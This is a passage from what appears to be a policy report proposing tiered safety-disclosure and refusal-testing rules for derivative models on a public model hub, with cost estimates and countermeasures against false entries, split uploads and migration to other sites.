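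These cases suggest that a hub can get a field filled in by requiring it, but that many entries will be false unless the hub checks them. Signing is also easier to automate than safety testing.

### A rule in tiers

The requirement should depend on how many people use a model and how much harm it could do. Downloads are a reasonable measure of use because they are concentrated in a small share of models. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) found that 1% of the models on Hugging Face accounted for 99% of downloads, and that more than 70% had none. Of today's 3 million models, 1% is 30,000.

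| Tier | Models covered | What the uploader provides | What the hub does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Every derivative, at upload | Base model and hash, both prefilled; either safety results or the statement "no safety tests run" | Shows the answer near the top of the page; spot-checks any reported rate |
| Widely used | The 30,000 most-downloaded models, and any derivative whose card claims that it is safe | The full structured record set out earlier | Runs its own refusal test and shows the result beside the uploader's |
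| High-risk | Derivatives with few safeguards left, made from base models able to give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons | The full record, a stated purpose and a contact whose identity the hub has confirmed | Tests the model, gates the download and leaves it out of default search results |

A new derivative has no downloads, so the hub would apply the basic tier at upload and move it to a higher tier if it became popular. The high-risk tier would apply from the start, regardless of downloads. A small derivative with no safeguards and little ability would stay in the basic tier.

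An uploader who left the basic fields blank could store the model privately but not list it. Older models could stay listed without these fields until they entered the top 30,000 or their owners changed the weights, so the hub would not have to contact the owners of 3 million models, many of whom no longer maintain them.

The hub should not penalize poor results in the basic and widely used tiers, so that uploaders have no reason to hide them or to train models that refuse almost everything. If an entry is false, the hub should first ask the uploader to correct it within, say, 14 days, then lower the model's placement in search, then remove the model.

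For high-risk models, the hub should ask people requesting access who they are and why they need the model. A security firm could get access this way, and access for such users is the main argument for hosting these models. Some applicants will lie, and anyone approved can pass the files on, so the requirement slows distribution but doesn't prevent it.

### What the tests would cost

Sending the 440 SORRY-Bench requests to 30,000 models five times each would produce 66 million answers, or about 68 billion tokens if every answer reached the 1,024-token maximum. This would cost about $81,000, or $2.70 per model, at the GPU price that Schnabl and colleagues paid for an eight-billion-parameter model.

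| Work | Volume | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Spot check of 48 answers on a month's uploads | 100,000 models, 4.8 million answers | $5,900 |
| Five runs of 440 harmful requests | 30,000 models, 66 million answers | $81,000 |
| The same with 250 harmless requests added | 30,000 models, 103.5 million answers | $127,000 |
| One person labelling 200 answers per model | 30,000 models, 6 million labels | $1.5 million |

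The first three figures are calculated as if every model were an eight-billion-parameter chat model. Many of the 30,000 classify images or transcribe speech and would not need this test, which lowers the total, but larger models raise it. If cost rises in proportion to size, a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $24 to test, and 30,000 of them about $700,000. Base models need testing too, but the hub can reuse each result for all derivatives that share the same settings.

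At the speed Schnabl and colleagues measured, the 66 million answers would take a single GPU more than ten years, or 130 GPUs a month. Software that handles many requests at once would cut the GPU time considerably. After the first round, the hub would test only models that were new to the list or had new weights. If there were 3,000 of these a month, testing them would cost about $8,000 a month.

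A judge model also has to score the answers. Even if that doubled the bill, the total would be far below the cost of human labels, which take 30 seconds each at $30 an hour (last row of the table). The hub could have people label answers from a few hundred models, chosen to cover each large family, and hand-check others only when the judge's verdict would change a conclusion. This could miss some of the judge's errors, because they can differ between two derivatives of the same base. Engineers to maintain the system and staff to handle complaints would probably cost more than the computing.

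Five runs may also be more than the hub needs at first. In Miller's example, getting five answers per request instead of one narrows the margin of error by only about a third. The hub could run everything once for about $16,000 and spend the rest on models whose results are disputed or differ sharply from the uploader's.

### False entries

The 48-answer spot check described earlier would catch most large lies, such as a reported rate of 5% when the true rate is 22%. If 5,000 of a month's uploads accurately reported a rate of 5%, the same check would wrongly flag about 45 of them. The hub should therefore run the full test on every flagged upload before contacting the uploader, which would cost around $120 for those 45.

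A firm could also run a test, dislike the result and tick "no safety tests run". The hub cannot detect this at upload, but the firm would gain little once the model became popular, because the hub would then publish its own test result.

An uploader might leave out the base model or name the wrong one. Comparing weights can expose this, but honest uploaders sometimes fail the comparison, so the hub should ask uploaders to explain a failure before penalizing them. The hub's own tests should also include held-out requests.

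### Splitting uploads

A rule based on downloads gives publishers a reason to split a model's downloads across several copies. Suppose a model needs 10,000 downloads a month to enter the top 30,000. A firm could publish the same derivative five times, with 4,000 monthly downloads for each copy, and keep every copy below the threshold despite a total of 20,000.

The hub should add up the downloads of files with the same hash, so that a firm can't split a model's downloads across identical copies. A firm could get around this by changing a single weight, so the hub should also group models from the same base whose weights are almost identical, including those on different accounts. It should count downloads of quantized copies towards the derivative they came from, since a popular model's users are often spread over many such copies.

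The grouping will sometimes be wrong. Two hobbyists who fine-tune the same base on the same public dataset may end up with nearly the same model. Such mistakes are acceptable because their only effect is that the hub tests the models sooner, at its own expense.

### Moving to other hubs

People move models to other sites when a hub bans them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after changing its policy, and that users re-uploaded many of them to Hugging Face. The 5,000 in the headline are about a tenth of the number deleted, so the ban seems to have made most of the deleted models harder to find, although some may have gone to sites that nobody searched.

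A required statement on the model card gives uploaders much less reason to leave than a ban does. A firm that wants customers would have to give up an audience of 18 million users to avoid writing "no safety tests run". Makers of models without safeguards have more to lose from gating, and some would probably leave.

Hubs could accept one another's records. A hash identifies the same file on any site, so a second hub could display the first hub's result, or recognise a file that the first had removed for breaking the law. The method fails if someone alters the file, and competing companies would have to agree on a format. It would still spare honest uploaders from repeating the work.

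### Small developers

A student uploading a sonnet-writing adapter would only have to confirm two prefilled fields and choose "no safety tests run". If the adapter became popular, the hub would run and pay for the tests.

Publishing the hub's results could still hurt hobbyists. An English test may give misleading results for a derivative made for Icelandic, and an automatic judge may misclassify dark fiction as compliance with a harmful request. The hub should show the uploader the result and the model's answers about 30 days before publication and provide a simple way to dispute them. The page should always state the test's language and settings. For high-risk models, the hub should gate access immediately and hear any appeal afterwards.

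Some small developers will find even a neutral label unfair, because large companies can afford to show good results in the same space. The hub could offer a free test to anyone who asks. If 5,000 uploaders a month accepted, it would cost about $13,500 a month at the price of testing an eight-billion-parameter model. The hub would need to publish every result to stop uploaders from showing only their luckiest ones.
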